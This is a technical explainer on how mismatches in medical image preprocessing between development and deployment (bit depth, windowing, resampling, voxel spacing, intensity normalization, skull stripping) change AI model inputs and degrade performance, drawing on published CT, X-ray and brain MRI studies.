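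The order of the steps therefore matters. If software windows the scan before reducing it to 8 bits, the range from 0 to 80 HU gets all 256 levels. If it first saves the full range in 8 bits and another program applies the window later, that range gets only about five. The second image still has the correct brightness and contrast, so checking its average or its minimum and maximum would probably miss the fault.

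Noise makes the loss smaller than this arithmetic suggests. When noise is larger than one grey step, neighbouring pixels of the same tissue are rounded to different grey levels, and their average stays close to the true value. A network that averages over many pixels can use that more accurate value, so the loss would probably matter less for a large organ than for a tiny calcification.

Bit depth can also cause a cruder error. Mustonen and colleagues saved their windowed slices as 16-bit PNG files, in which white is 65,535. If a hospital exported 8-bit files, in which white is 255, and the code still divided by 65,535, the brightest pixel would become 0.004. The network would receive an almost black image with the right shape and number type. A 12-bit X-ray stored unscaled in a 16-bit file causes a milder version of the problem, because its brightest possible value, 4,095, becomes 0.06.

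### Training at a different bit depth

Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of bit depth on chest X-ray classification in *WindowNet*. They used MIMIC, which has 377,110 chest X-rays from 65,379 patients and was at the time the only large public chest X-ray dataset with full 12-bit values. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, once on 8-bit and once on 12-bit images, all reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. The mean AUC over 14 labels was 0.759 at 8 bits and 0.772 at 12 bits. AUC was higher at 12 bits for 12 of the labels, but the 95% confidence intervals overlapped for all 14.

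Wollek and colleagues then tested windowing. The best single fixed window barely helped, with a mean AUC of 0.775. WindowNet adds a first layer that applies 14 windows in parallel. Each window multiplies the pixel value by 255/w, adds an offset that depends on the centre, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 255. The multiplier and offset are network weights, so training can adjust the windows along with the rest of the network. *Practical Window Setting Optimization for Medical Image Deep Learning* (2018) had already used learned windows in CT to detect brain haemorrhage and urinary stones.

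WindowNet's mean AUC was 0.812. The same design without clipping or the chosen starting windows reached 0.790, so only part of the gain came from windowing. Compared with the 8-bit network, WindowNet raised AUC from 0.802 to 0.886 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) but lowered it from 0.664 to 0.615 for fractures.

All these results compare preprocessing choices, each used for both training and testing, so they don't measure the effect of a mismatch. If A is the 12-bit pipeline and B the 8-bit one, 0.772 is S(A→A) and 0.759 is S(B→B). Wollek and colleagues did not measure S(A→B), the score of the 12-bit network on 8-bit images.

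Such a mismatch could easily arise, because ChestX-ray14, another widely used collection, was converted to 8 bits before its release. A developer who trains on it must reproduce somebody else's conversion for the 12-bit files that hospitals produce. A network with learned windows has less of this problem, because its windows are part of the trained weights and nobody has to copy them into the hospital's pipeline. Its input values still need to be on the right scale.

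In *Artificial Intelligence Pipeline for Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Detection*, Añez, Conti and colleagues (2025) converted mammograms from DICOM to 8-bit PNG files for convenience, and validation performance fell compared with using the DICOM data directly. Exporting 16-bit PNG files instead eliminated the loss. They call the drop "measurable" but give no figures, so it is hard to compare with the 0.013 difference in AUC from WindowNet. Here, too, the networks seem to have been trained and validated on the same format.

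Their demonstration program accepts DICOM or PNG uploads and applies the same preprocessing as in training. If a user uploads an 8-bit PNG, the program can resize and normalize it correctly but can't restore the missing grey levels, so the model's input can still differ from the images it was trained on.

Evidence from microscopy is mixed. In *PhagoStat a scalable and interpretable end to end framework for efficient quantification* (2023), a network trained to segment cells in 8-bit images did slightly better than an identical network trained on 16-bit images, with a test loss of 0.0802 against 0.0827, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. *Quantifying the effect of image compression on supervised learning applications* (2020) found that converting 16-bit images to 8 bits changed segmentation predictions by 5% in one three-dimensional dataset and by 15% in another. Both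 changes were many times larger than the networks' estimated uncertainty, though the changed predictions weren't necessarily worse.

### Changing the window at test time

Abboud and Kadoury (2023), in *Impact of train- and test-time Hounsfield unit window variation on CT segmentation*, come closest to directly testing a window mismatch. They varied the window's centre and width both when training networks to outline liver lesions and when testing them, and found that either could significantly affect performance. They also used this sensitivity to estimate a network's uncertainty with little computation, by running it on the same scan with several windows and checking where its outlines disagreed.

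The risk may be greater for vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, because many of them take ordinary pictures, which contain no Hounsfield units. A pixel with grey level 140 out of 255 represents about 60 HU if the window had centre 40 and width 400, 44 HU if it had the same centre and width 80, and −526 HU in the lung window. If a user uploads a screenshot, the model receives the image in whatever window was on the screen. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* describes a simple precaution for CT, in which each request contained the same slice in a lung and a mediastinal window and identified both windows in the text.

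Several systems put a different window into each of the red, green and blue channels. *Representation geometry shapes task performance in vision-language modeling for CT enterography* (2026) found that this worked best of the encodings it compared on CT of the small bowel, with 56.8% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 33%. There is no standard order for the windows, so the order is another setting that must match between development and deployment. SliceWorld puts the lung window in red and the bone window in blue, so soft tissue at 40 HU is 0.93 in red and 0.26 in blue. Software that swapped the two channels would swap these values and still produce a valid colour picture.

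*XGLASS* (2026) presents a method for selecting the CT slices most likely to show a finding, and tests whether it helps two existing vision-language models, MedGemma and Lingshu. One comparison changed only how the slices were rendered, using either three windows in the colour channels or one wide window (−1024 to 1024 HU) repeated in all three. Selecting slices improved F1 with both renderings. This supports the method, but the models may still have given different answers about the same slice when the rendering changed.

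*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five vision-language models that are now old, including MedGemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on altered medical images. Shifting the window level had a "moderate impact" on question-answering accuracy, while blurring, the most harmful change, lowered it by about 8 percentage points. The strength of each change was set by how similar the altered image remained to the original, so blur and window shifts can be compared, but the shifts don't correspond to any particular wrong window. The images in the question set had also already been converted for display, so a shift could only brighten or darken what was left after clipping. A hospital that applied the wrong window to the original scan would clip different tissue, and the effect could be larger.

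No published experiment seems to have changed only the window or bit depth for a commercial CT or chest X-ray product. The bone age test on the 16Bit model is partly similar. Moving a window's centre changes brightness and changing its width changes contrast, and that finished product could not handle either change reliably.

Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, cite a study of screening mammograms in which an AI tool began to recall about four times as many cases after an upgrade to the image processing software. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images in a way that people could hardly see. This change was in the stored images, before any AI pipeline read them, so windowing did not cause it. Readjusting the tool's decision threshold returned the recall rate to normal, which suggests that the upgrade had mainly shifted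 the scores rather than changing their order.

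## What happens when resizing or voxel spacing differs?

Resizing and resampling change an image's grid, so a mismatch at these steps can alter the size, shape or sharpness of the anatomy even when windowing has set the grey values correctly. The network receives an array of values without their physical spacing, so a large nodule on a coarse grid can look the same as a small one on a fine grid.

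### Fitting an image into a fixed shape

Many networks for two-dimensional images accept only one input size, such as 224 × 224 pixels, and medical images rarely have that shape. A pipeline can stretch the image to fit, which distorts its proportions. It can also shrink the image evenly and fill the rest with a constant value (padding or letterboxing), or crop whatever doesn't fit. Each method produces an array of the required shape, so a hospital that uses the wrong one gets no error message.

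Padding with zeros can also produce different borders, depending on when it happens. For example, the developer's pipeline might map −160 to 240 HU to the range 0 to 1 and then pad with zeros, which gives a black border. If the hospital pads with zeros before windowing, the border has a value of 0 HU, the same as water, and windowing maps it to 0.40, which is grey.

In the fetal ultrasound experiment described earlier, stretching the images instead of padding them tripled the mean error in head circumference, to about 49 mm. The handheld probe's images were 987 pixels wide and 1,424 high, a width-to-height ratio of 0.69, but the network's input had a ratio of 1.50. Stretching therefore squashed each head vertically by a factor of about 2.2 relative to its width.

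According to *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, the networks under-measured the head in every case. The average shortfall was 16%, enough to make a fetus seem several weeks younger than it is. The software mapped each network's outline back to the original proportions before measuring it. Without this step, a round head with a circumference of 312 mm, the average in the study, would have measured about 235 mm. Mapping a perfect outline of the squashed head back would have given the right circumference, so the outlines must have been too small. The developers had varied the training images with flips, rotations and 15% changes in size, none of which resembles a 2.2-fold squash.

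Lost detail can't explain the error. With padding, the scan filled only 46% of the input's width and so had fewer than half as many pixels as when it was stretched, yet the error was a third as large. Stretching also made the mean error vary more across the five networks, which differed only in their random starting weights. The standard deviation was 12.03 mm with stretching and 0.57 mm with padding.

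With the best pipeline, which located the head and then cropped around it, the error on handheld images was still 16.12 mm, 6.9 times the 2.34 mm error on hospital images. Part of this gap comes from the reference measurement, which for the handheld images was made on a different machine the same day. Compared with a manual tracing of the handheld image itself, the error was 10.48 mm, and the tracings differed from the hospital record by about as much. The rest of the gap is probably because the probe's images were unfamiliar to the model.

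The paper attributes about a third of the total gap to preprocessing, but based on its own figures, the share appears to be larger. With stretching, the error was 47 mm higher than on hospital images, and better preprocessing removed 33 mm of that difference, or about 70%. The exact share is uncertain because the data cover only 18 patients from one clinic.

Cropping can also change a trained model's output. *Virtual-Eyes* (2025) describes a quality-control pipeline for lung CT that removes some of the context in a scan. Sybil, a network that predicts lung cancer risk, gave lower probabilities and was less sensitive on the pipeline's output than on the raw scans. Cleaning scans does not necessarily help a network that was trained without that step.

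### The same size by a different route

Two image arrays with the same size and proportions can still differ if one was shrunk and then enlarged. A 64 × 64 image has 4,096 pixels, but if software enlarged it from 28 × 28, those pixels are all computed from 784 values and the image is blurred.

In Gavril and colleagues' MedMNIST experiment, training on sharp images and testing on enlarged ones lowered the overall score from 0.733 to 0.568. The effect varied widely between tasks. Besides the large drop on colon slides, macro-F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.57 on breast ultrasound and from 0.73 to 0.47 on cross-sectional retinal scans, but only from 0.78 to 0.71 on one of the three CT organ tasks.

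Both runs used the same test images, which had already lost their fine detail, so that loss caused none of the drop in the overall score. Presumably, the network trained on sharp images had learned to rely on that detail and the one trained on enlarged images had not. Losing the detail may have limited both networks, but Gavril and colleagues did not report a test on native 64-pixel images, so the size of that effect is unknown.

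A hospital could reproduce this fault by sending an AI tool small preview images, which the tool's pipeline then enlarges to the target size. Shrinking an image in two stages instead of one, or without antialiasing, also changes the pixel values, even though the final size is the same.

Sharper images can also make a model perform worse. *DALE-CT* (2026) presents a network that summarises chest CT slices for use by other models. Its developers trained it on crops of 144 × 144 and 256 × 256 pixels, and it did worse on slices at up to 512 × 512. They attribute this to the larger slices showing the anatomy at a scale that was absent from training.

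### Voxel spacing and the size of a nodule

Voxel spacing is the distance in millimetres between the centres of neighbouring voxels. A structure of length L spans L / s voxels at spacing s, so a lung nodule 8 mm across spans 8 voxels at 1.0 mm spacing and about 11.4 at 0.7 mm.

Software that treats every voxel as a 1 mm cube would measure the second nodule as 11.4 mm across. It would calculate the volume as 782 mm³ instead of 268 mm³, which is too large by a factor of (1 / 0.7)³, or about 2.9. If a patient had one scan at 1.0 mm and a later one at 0.7 mm, an unchanged nodule would seem to have almost tripled in volume, which could suggest cancer.

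That error arises when software measures a nodule the network has already found, but the spacing can also cause errors in the network itself. In the input to a network trained at 1.0 mm, the nodule would appear 43% wider than the 8 mm nodules in the training data, and the network might treat it as a larger one. *Detection, growth quantification and malignancy prediction of pulmonary nodules* (2021) describes a system that avoids both problems by resampling a patient's earlier and later scans to 1 mm before comparing them.

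Voxel spacing varies a lot in practice, especially between slices. The lung scans used in *False Positive Reduction in Lung Computed Tomography Images using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) had slices 0.5 to 2.5 mm apart, so 10 mm of lung could span anywhere from 4 to 20 slices.

The pipeline has to work out the voxel spacing from the DICOM header. *Machine-Learning-Based Multiple Abnormality Prediction with Large-Scale Chest Computed Tomography Volumes* (2020) takes the spacing within a slice from the Pixel Spacing field and calculates the spacing between slices from the positions of adjacent slices. Slice thickness is not a reliable substitute for the spacing between slices, because slices can overlap. If a scanner reconstructs a slice 1.25 mm thick every 0.625 mm, software that uses the thickness as the spacing will make the patient appear twice as long.

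Converting an image to another format can lose its voxel spacing, since an ordinary picture file or a plain array may not record it. According to the guide *Pre processing*, the segmentation toolkit Biom3d resamples an image when its metadata includes the spacing. A file without this information would therefore stay on its original grid.

Some developers fix the number of voxels instead of the spacing. For *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2025), they resampled every chest CT to 256 × 256 × 256 voxels, which gives each axis a new spacing of

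new spacing = original size × original spacing / 256.

With this method, the apparent size of a nodule depends on how much of the body the scan covers. If a chest scan is 300 mm long, each slice represents 1.17 mm and an 8 mm nodule spans 6.8 slices. If the hospital sends a 600 mm scan of the chest and abdomen, the same nodule spans 3.4 slices. The developers had radiologists exclude training scans that showed other parts of the body or only part of the chest. A hospital would need a similar check to keep nodules at the expected scale.

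Resampling rules can differ between scan types, even for the same network. *Astra* (2026) describes a system that writes CT reports using a pretrained network called Merlin. The system resamples chest scans to 160 slices of 224 × 224 pixels, whatever their spacing, but resamples abdominal scans to voxels of 1.5 × 1.5 × 3.0 mm. Someone who rebuilt the pipeline from the abdominal settings alone would resample chest scans incorrectly.

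### A coronary CT model at the wrong spacing

Leccardi, Moglia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Segmentation*, directly tested a spacing mismatch in three dimensions. They trained one network to locate the coronary ostia, the two points where the left and right coronary arteries leave the aorta, on heart CT scans resampled to 0.5 mm. They then ran it on 58 other scans at that spacing and at coarser ones, and counted an error of more than 5 mm as a failure.

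| Spacing of test scans | Median error, left | Failures, left | Failures, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm (as in training) | 0.85 mm | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 mm | 1.03 mm | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 mm | 1.27 mm | 3.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 mm | 2.35 mm | 22.4% | 3.4% |
| 1.5 mm | 87.8 mm | 100% | 100% |

A coarser grid also discards detail, so these results alone don't show that the mismatch caused the failures. But Leccardi and colleagues also trained the same type of network at 1.0 mm and 1.5 mm spacing and tested each version at its own spacing. Neither version had any failures. The median error for the left ostium was 1.01 mm at 1.0 mm spacing and 1.30 mm at 1.5 mm.

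These results separate the effect of a preprocessing choice from the effect of a mismatch. When the network trained at 0.5 mm spacing was run at 1.0 mm, the median error for the left ostium rose by 1.50 mm. Retraining at 1.0 mm removed the 1.34 mm caused by the mismatch, and the remaining 0.16 mm came from the coarser grid.

When a network trained at 0.5 mm voxel spacing is given scans at 1.0 mm, every structure spans half as many voxels as it did in training, and each 128 × 128 × 128 voxel block the network processes covers twice the distance in each direction. *LatticeRank* (2026), a paper on segmentation at different spacings, argues that blur is only part of the problem. Coarser spacing also means fewer slices, so the network's pooling steps, which merge neighbouring voxels, combine different stretches of anatomy than they did in training.

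At 1.5 mm voxel spacing, the network still returned a point for every ostium, typically about 9 cm from the right place. A cardiologist who saw that point on the scan would reject it at once, but software that used it to start tracing the artery might not. The smaller errors at 0.8 or 0.9 mm spacing would be harder for anyone to notice.

A wrong header could cause the same failure in a hospital. If a scan's true spacing is 0.5 mm but its header gives 0.25 mm, software that resamples to 0.5 mm would halve the number of voxels along each axis, making the true spacing 1.0 mm. Leccardi and colleagues conclude that their pipeline requires a correct spacing in the header. They tested the mismatch on only one network, trained once, and did not try spacings finer than 0.5 mm, which would make the anatomy look larger instead of smaller.

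Other studies of spacing mostly compare preprocessing choices. *Towards Voxel Spacing Consistency for Medical Image Segmentation* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares training and testing nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system, at each scan's original spacing with doing both at one common spacing. The common spacing raised the Dice score from 0.816 to 0.891 on MRI of the lower spine, but only from 0.851 to 0.861 on brain tumours. The training data included artificially coarsened copies of the scans, so spacing varied more than in the original collections.

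Resampling scans to a common voxel spacing can also make segmentation less accurate. *A Comprehensive Framework for Automated Segmentation of Perivascular Spaces in Brain MRI* (2024) reports results for segmenting the tiny fluid-filled channels around the brain's blood vessels. An nnU-Net that ignored spacing had a mean Dice score of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the best version with resampling, at 0.75 mm, and 0.41 for one at 1.0 mm. A hospital that doesn't know what spacing the developer used therefore can't safely rely on a default.

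If matching the exact training grid isn't practical, a pipeline can keep voxel spacing within the range the network has seen. *VoxForge* (2026) compares pretrained networks that expect different spacings. For most of them, its pipeline adjusts each axis of a dataset's native spacing only as far as needed to reach the range used in pretraining. This limits the mismatch but can't restore lost anatomy. For example, a lung nodule detector in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lost 19 percentage points of sensitivity on simulated 5 mm slices, which represent a change in the scan itself.

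### Interpolation and the order of steps

Even with the right target spacing, the pipeline has to calculate values between the original voxels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest value. Linear interpolation takes a weighted average of the two nearest values along each axis, and cubic interpolation fits a smooth curve through more of them. Pipelines normally use nearest-neighbour interpolation for label maps, in which numbers stand for organs. If 1 is liver, 2 is kidney and 3 is spleen, averaging the liver and spleen labels would give the label for kidney.

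Cubic interpolation can create values that are not in the scan. One common version calculates the point halfway between two voxels from four values in a row, with weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If the first three voxels are nodule at 40 HU and the fourth is lung at −850 HU, the result is 96 HU, which is brighter than the nodule, whereas linear interpolation gives 40 HU. Cubic interpolation can also be less accurate overall. In a study by You and colleagues that reconstructed MRI volumes from coarser copies, linear interpolation came closer to the originals than cubic on all three datasets by the usual measure of pixel error.

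A module for running nnU-Net networks in MeVisLab, an image-processing platform, resamples images differently from nnU-Net itself. According to Moltz in *PreprocessForNNUNetInference*, part of the MeVisLab documentation, nnU-Net by default uses a third-order spline, a kind of cubic curve, but the module uses Lanczos3 because it was easier to implement. The difference is probably small for most scans, but the documentation gives no measurements.

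The order of the steps matters only for some operations. Linear and cubic interpolation both calculate a weighted sum of values vᵢ, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. For any fixed multiplier a and offset b,

Σ wᵢ(a·vᵢ + b) = a·Σ wᵢvᵢ + b.

A pipeline can therefore apply a constant rescale slope and intercept, or normalize with a fixed mean and standard deviation, before or after resampling and get the same array apart from rounding. With clipping and conversion to 8 bits, the order can change the result, as it did in the earlier example of soft tissue next to bone.

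The order of resampling and windowing can also change a nodule's apparent size. Suppose a nodule at 40 HU sits next to lung at −850 HU, the window runs from −160 to 240 HU, and a new voxel falls halfway between the two tissues. If resampling comes first, the new voxel averages −405 HU and windowing clips it to 0, the same black as the lung. If windowing comes first, the nodule is 0.50 and the lung is 0, so the new voxel is 0.25. With resampling first, a voxel at the edge has to be about 78% nodule before it is brighter than black, so the nodule looks smaller. A lung window from −1000 to 400 HU contains both tissues, so the order would make no difference with linear interpolation.

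Some developers resize images before windowing them, and others window first. Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, resampled abdominal CT to 1.5 mm and then applied the window from −160 to 240 HU. When they adapted their networks to new tasks, they deliberately kept the resolution and intensity steps the same as in pretraining. In *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography* (2026), the pipeline for one network windows each slice, converts it to 8 bits and then resizes it. The sample description in *Best Practices and Scoring System on Reviewing A.I. based Medical Imaging Papers* (2022) follows the same order and specifies that padding and resizing took place in both training and inference.

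Documentation doesn't always make the order of preprocessing steps clear. Biom3d's preprocessing guide lists normalization before resampling, while its code reference lists resampling first, then clipping and normalization. Two people who rebuilt the pipeline from different pages could get different arrays from the same image.

No published experiment seems to have tested a network trained with one order and run with the other. The two orders give different results mainly at sharp boundaries, so a mismatch probably affects small nodules and thin vessels more than large organs, where edge voxels make up a smaller share of the volume.

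## How do intensity normalization and skull stripping cause errors?

On CT, a developer can pick one range of Hounsfield units and use it for every scan. MRI and ordinary X-rays have no such units, so the pipeline usually computes a scale from each image. A tissue's normalized value then depends on what else is in the image. Skull stripping removes part of the image, so skipping it or using different software can change the value of every voxel in the brain.

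### Five ways to normalize an image

In this table, x is a pixel's value before normalization and y is its value afterwards. F(x) is the share of the image's pixels with a value of x or less.

| Method | Formula | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | y = (x − min) / (max − min) | The darkest and brightest pixels |
| Percentile | y = (x − p_low) / (p_high − p_low), clipped to 0–1 | Two percentiles of the image's values |
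| Z-score | y = (x − mean) / SD | Every pixel that enters the mean and standard deviation (SD) |
| Fixed constant | y = x / k | Nothing in the image |
| Histogram matching | y = the reference value at which F_ref(y) = F(x) | Every pixel, and a set of reference images |

Dividing by a fixed constant is the only one of these methods that doesn't use the rest of the image. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022) divided brain MRI values by 450 in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* to bring them into the range from 0 to 1. This was reasonable because all their subjects were scanned with the same protocol on the same type of scanner. If another hospital's scanner stored the same tissue at twice the value, every input would double, whereas the other methods would cancel the factor of two.

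Histogram matching also depends on other images, because it needs a reference. *Negligible effect of brain MRI data preprocessing for tumor segmentation* (Kondrateva, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2022) tested it with a reference estimated from the training scans and applied unchanged to the test scans. A hospital has to use the training reference too, because it will get different values if it runs the same code but builds the reference from its own scans. A simpler histogram-based method divides each brain scan by the intensity of its white matter peak.

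Networks for the same kind of scan can need different intensity normalization. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) lists the settings for several pretrained networks run on brain MRI. MedicalNet takes z-scores calculated over non-zero voxels, BrainFM takes min-max values from 0 to 1, and 3DINO takes values from −1 to 1, with cut-offs at the 0.05th and 99.95th percentiles. A developer who swapped networks but kept the old pipeline would give the new network a valid array on the wrong scale.

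### How one bright object changes the whole image

If an X-ray has values from 0 to 2000, min-max normalization maps tissue with a value of 1000 to 0.5. If a metal marker raises the maximum to 4000, the same tissue maps to 0.25, and all the anatomy falls in the lower half of the range.

Percentile normalization helps only if the marker covers fewer pixels than the cut-off leaves out. In an image of a million pixels, a cut-off at the 99th percentile leaves out the brightest 10,000, so a marker of 5,000 pixels would barely change the scale. 3DINO's cut-off at the 99.95th percentile would leave out only 500, so the same marker would set the scale.

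The z-score changes less. If the rest of the image has a mean of 1000 and an SD of 500, the 5,000-pixel marker raises the mean to about 1015 and the SD to about 542. Tissue with a value of 1500 then scores about +0.9 instead of +1.0.

The marker is part of the scan, so it isn't a preprocessing mismatch by itself, but it causes one if the training pipeline crops it out before normalizing and the hospital crops it out afterwards. Both arrays would then show the same anatomy, but the hospital's values would be half what they should be.

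Brain MRI can contain markers too. Nishimaki, Iyatomi and Oishi (2025), in *A Neural Network Approach to Identify Left–Right Orientation of Anatomical Brain MRI*, note that some scans show a capsule of vitamin E or fish oil at the temple, marking the side. The capsule is on the right in one public collection, ADNI2, and on the left in another, OASIS1. Skull stripping removes the capsule and, if done before normalization, prevents it from affecting that step.

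### Chest X-rays with different histories

Public chest X-ray collections differ in the processing that the images had before release. The JPEG edition of MIMIC, the collection that the WindowNet experiments used in its 12-bit form, went through histogram equalization. This replaces each value with its rank in the image:

y = F(x).

ChestX-ray14 instead uses the default window in each image's DICOM header. A hospital's DICOM file normally lacks the equalization applied to the JPEG images, so a network trained on those images needs a pipeline that adds it.

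Histogram equalization and min-max normalization can give the same pixel very different values. If 60% of the pixels in an X-ray have a value of 1000 or less and the range is 0 to 4000, equalization maps 1000 to 0.60, while min-max normalization maps it to 0.25. The resulting images differ in contrast as well as brightness, because equalization stretches the ranges that contain many pixels and compresses the others.

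Equalization also depends on how much empty background the image contains. If a black border makes up 20% of the hospital's version of the image, and the training images had no border, a pixel's rank changes from y to 0.20 + 0.80y. The tissue at 0.60 moves to 0.68. Cropping the border prevents this shift only if it is done before equalization.

### Why skull stripping shifts the normalization

A skull-stripping tool identifies the brain voxels, which form the brain mask, and sets all other voxels to zero. Developers use it to restrict a network's input to the brain. The mask also determines which voxels are used in intensity normalization.

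Suppose the brain has a mean intensity of 500 and an SD of 100. A voxel with an intensity of 600 has a normalized value of (600 − 500) / 100 = +1.0. The whole volume, which includes the skull, scalp and surrounding air, might have a mean of 200 and an SD of 250. If the hospital skips skull stripping and normalizes over the whole volume, the same voxel has a value of (600 − 200) / 250 = +1.6.

The change affects contrast too. If z is a voxel's score with brain-only statistics, its score with whole-volume statistics is

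z′ = 0.4z + 1.2.

Voxels with values of 400 and 600 used to normalize to −1.0 and +1.0, and now normalize to +0.8 and +1.6. The difference between them has shrunk from 2.0 to 0.8, and both are now brighter than average. Applying the missing brain mask after normalization would remove the skull from the image but leave these wrong values in the brain.

Calculating z-scores only over non-zero voxels, as Luu and Tuchinov did for several networks, still gives different results on stripped and unstripped scans. In a stripped scan the non-zero voxels are the brain, but in an unstripped scan they also include the skull, the scalp, and any noise in the air around the head.

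The background can also cause a mismatch, even when the mean and SD are right. If the pipeline normalizes only the brain and leaves the background at 0, the background has the same value as average brain tissue. If it applies the formula to every voxel, the background becomes (0 − 500) / 100 = −5. Only the second version produces a sharp edge between the brain and the background, so a network trained on one version has no training examples of the boundary in the other.

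### Rebuilding the BraTS pipeline

Many brain tumour networks train on data from BraTS, an annual competition to outline tumours on MRI. Each patient has four types of image: T1, T1 with contrast dye, T2, and FLAIR, a T2 variant that darkens fluid. Participants receive these images already processed, so they can build a successful network without running the processing pipeline that a hospital would need.

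*Towards fully automated deep-learning-based brain tumor segmentation* (Pacheco, Cassia and Silva, 2022) describes three main steps in the organisers' pipeline. The organisers first register each brain to SRI24, a standard brain atlas, by finding the rotation, shift or other transformation that lines the two images up. They then interpolate the images to voxels of 1 × 1 × 1 mm. Finally, they strip the skull, and experts correct the brain masks by hand.

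Anyone who runs a BraTS network on hospital scans has to reproduce the atlas, voxel size and brain mask, align the four images with each other, and feed them to the network in the right order. The intensities also have to be normalized. Pacheco and colleagues left this step out of their version of the pipeline because nnU-Net, which they used, does it internally, but another program's network might need it as a separate step.

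Published accounts of the pipeline differ. Kondrateva and colleagues list bias field correction as a step, but Pacheco and colleagues do not. A bias field is a gradual change in brightness across an MRI scan caused by the scanner, and N4 is the program usually used to remove it. In their own experiments, Kondrateva and colleagues also registered scans to SRI24 with a non-rigid method, which can deform the brain, whereas Pacheco and colleagues used a rigid method, which only rotates and shifts it.

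Measurements on example scans suggest that these details affect the array. Luu, Benedichuk and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets*, found that N4 lowered the variation in brightness within tissue (SD divided by mean) from 0.207 to 0.163. N4's correction varies across the image, so a later normalization step that applies one formula to the whole image can't replace it. When they used deformable registration to align a T2 scan from BraTS with another standard brain template, most of the deviations from the template were near the edges of lesions and the fluid-filled ventricles. Tumour outlines are therefore likely to be sensitive to the type of registration.

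Pacheco and colleagues checked their rebuilt pipeline by comparing its images with the official ones within the brain. The average correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.89 when the official images were shifted by 1 mm. To get this close, they aligned each scan with both the atlas and the official version of the same scan. A hospital can't do the second alignment because the competition has no official versions of its patients' scans.

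### Tumour outlines with different brain masks

Pacheco and colleagues then tested what happens when a hospital replaces the hand-corrected brain masks with automatic ones. They trained nnU-Net on the official images of 369 patients and tested it on 76 others, for whom they had the raw scans. Only the stripping tool changed between tests. They also repeated the experiment with 167 training patients. The table gives the median Dice score of the three-dimensional network, averaged over three tumour regions:

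| Stripping of the test scans | Dice, 369 training patients | Dice, 167 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected by hand, as in training | 0.831 | 0.817 |
| HD-BET | 0.826 | 0.805 |
| BET with bias reduction | 0.810 | 0.803 |
| BET | 0.777 | 0.638 |
| FreeSurfer | 0.696 | 0.628 |

HD-BET, itself a neural network, barely lowered the score. FreeSurfer, an older, widely used package, lowered it by 0.135 compared with the hand-corrected masks. The abstract's figure of 15.7% is the relative difference between FreeSurfer and HD-BET. The 95th percentile of the distance between the predicted and true tumour surfaces also rose, from 4.0 with hand-corrected masks to 8.8 with FreeSurfer.

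A program's settings can also affect the result. BET has an option that repeatedly removes the bias field, and switching it on raised the score from 0.777 to 0.810. It also raised the average processing time from 2.5 to 179 seconds, so a hospital might leave it off to save time.

With BET, the network trained on fewer patients lost 0.179, compared with 0.054 for the other network. This suggests that a larger training set can make a network less sensitive to a different mask, although the smaller set also left out the patients from BraTS's other sources. The two networks scored nearly the same with hand-corrected masks, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

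A developer can't judge from a brain mask's overall accuracy how well the tumour network will perform. In one example from the study, DeepMedic's brain mask had a Dice score of 0.96 and BrainMaGe's had 0.92. But DeepMedic's mask had cut away brain tissue around the tumour, and the tumour outline scored only 0.57, compared with 0.80 using BrainMaGe's. Retraining can't restore tissue that the tool has removed. Pacheco and colleagues did not train a network on FreeSurfer's masks, so it is unclear how much of the 0.135 loss could be recovered by retraining.

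They trained networks without any skull stripping on the 167 patients with raw scans. The three-dimensional version scored 0.815 on unstripped test scans, almost the same as the 0.817 it scored when trained and tested with hand-corrected masks. The two-dimensional version dropped more, from 0.809 to 0.753. In these comparisons, the training and test scans were prepared the same way. The study doesn't report how a network trained on stripped scans performs on scans with no stripping at all, as would happen if a hospital left out the step.

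### A network that tolerated a different tool

Changing the skull-stripping tool made no practical difference to LatNet, a network that Nishimaki and colleagues built to detect brain scans with left and right reversed. They trained it on 350 scans stripped with OpenMAP-T1, then tested it on 3,056 other scans from eight datasets, each in its original and flipped form. LatNet made 10 errors on the 6,112 images when they were stripped with OpenMAP-T1 and 9 when they were stripped with HD-BET.

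The test checked whether a network could learn to tell left from right using small asymmetries that the software might introduce into a brain mask, rather than using the brain itself. The result makes this unlikely. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, also highlighted a region near the right ear that differs in size between the two sides.

The network was probably tolerant because it worked on a coarse 2 mm grid and because Nishimaki and colleagues randomly rotated and shifted the training images. They also clipped values more than three SDs above the mean, which probably helped by limiting the effect of unusually bright voxels. Both stripping tools are modern neural networks, so their masks may have been very similar. The result may not hold for a less accurate tool such as FreeSurfer, or for a task that depends on tissue at the edge of the brain.

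### Stripping tools have input requirements too

A skull-stripping network has its own training data and preprocessing, so a mismatch can arise before the scan reaches the main network. Schulz, Dragendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Skull stripping tools in pediatric T2-weighted MRI scans*, compared seven tools on 199 scans of children under five, using brain outlines that a medical student drew and a neuroradiologist checked. They ran each tool on the original scans and again after padding, contrast enhancement, removal of objects outside the head, and min-max normalization.

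The extra processing raised BET's median Dice score by 0.038 but lowered the medians of the three SynthStrip tools by up to 0.054. HD-BET's median fell slightly, but its worst results improved considerably. A hospital that standardized its scans before skull stripping could therefore improve one tool's masks and worsen another's. With the better input for each tool, median scores ranged from 0.934 for BET to 0.961 for SynthStrip.

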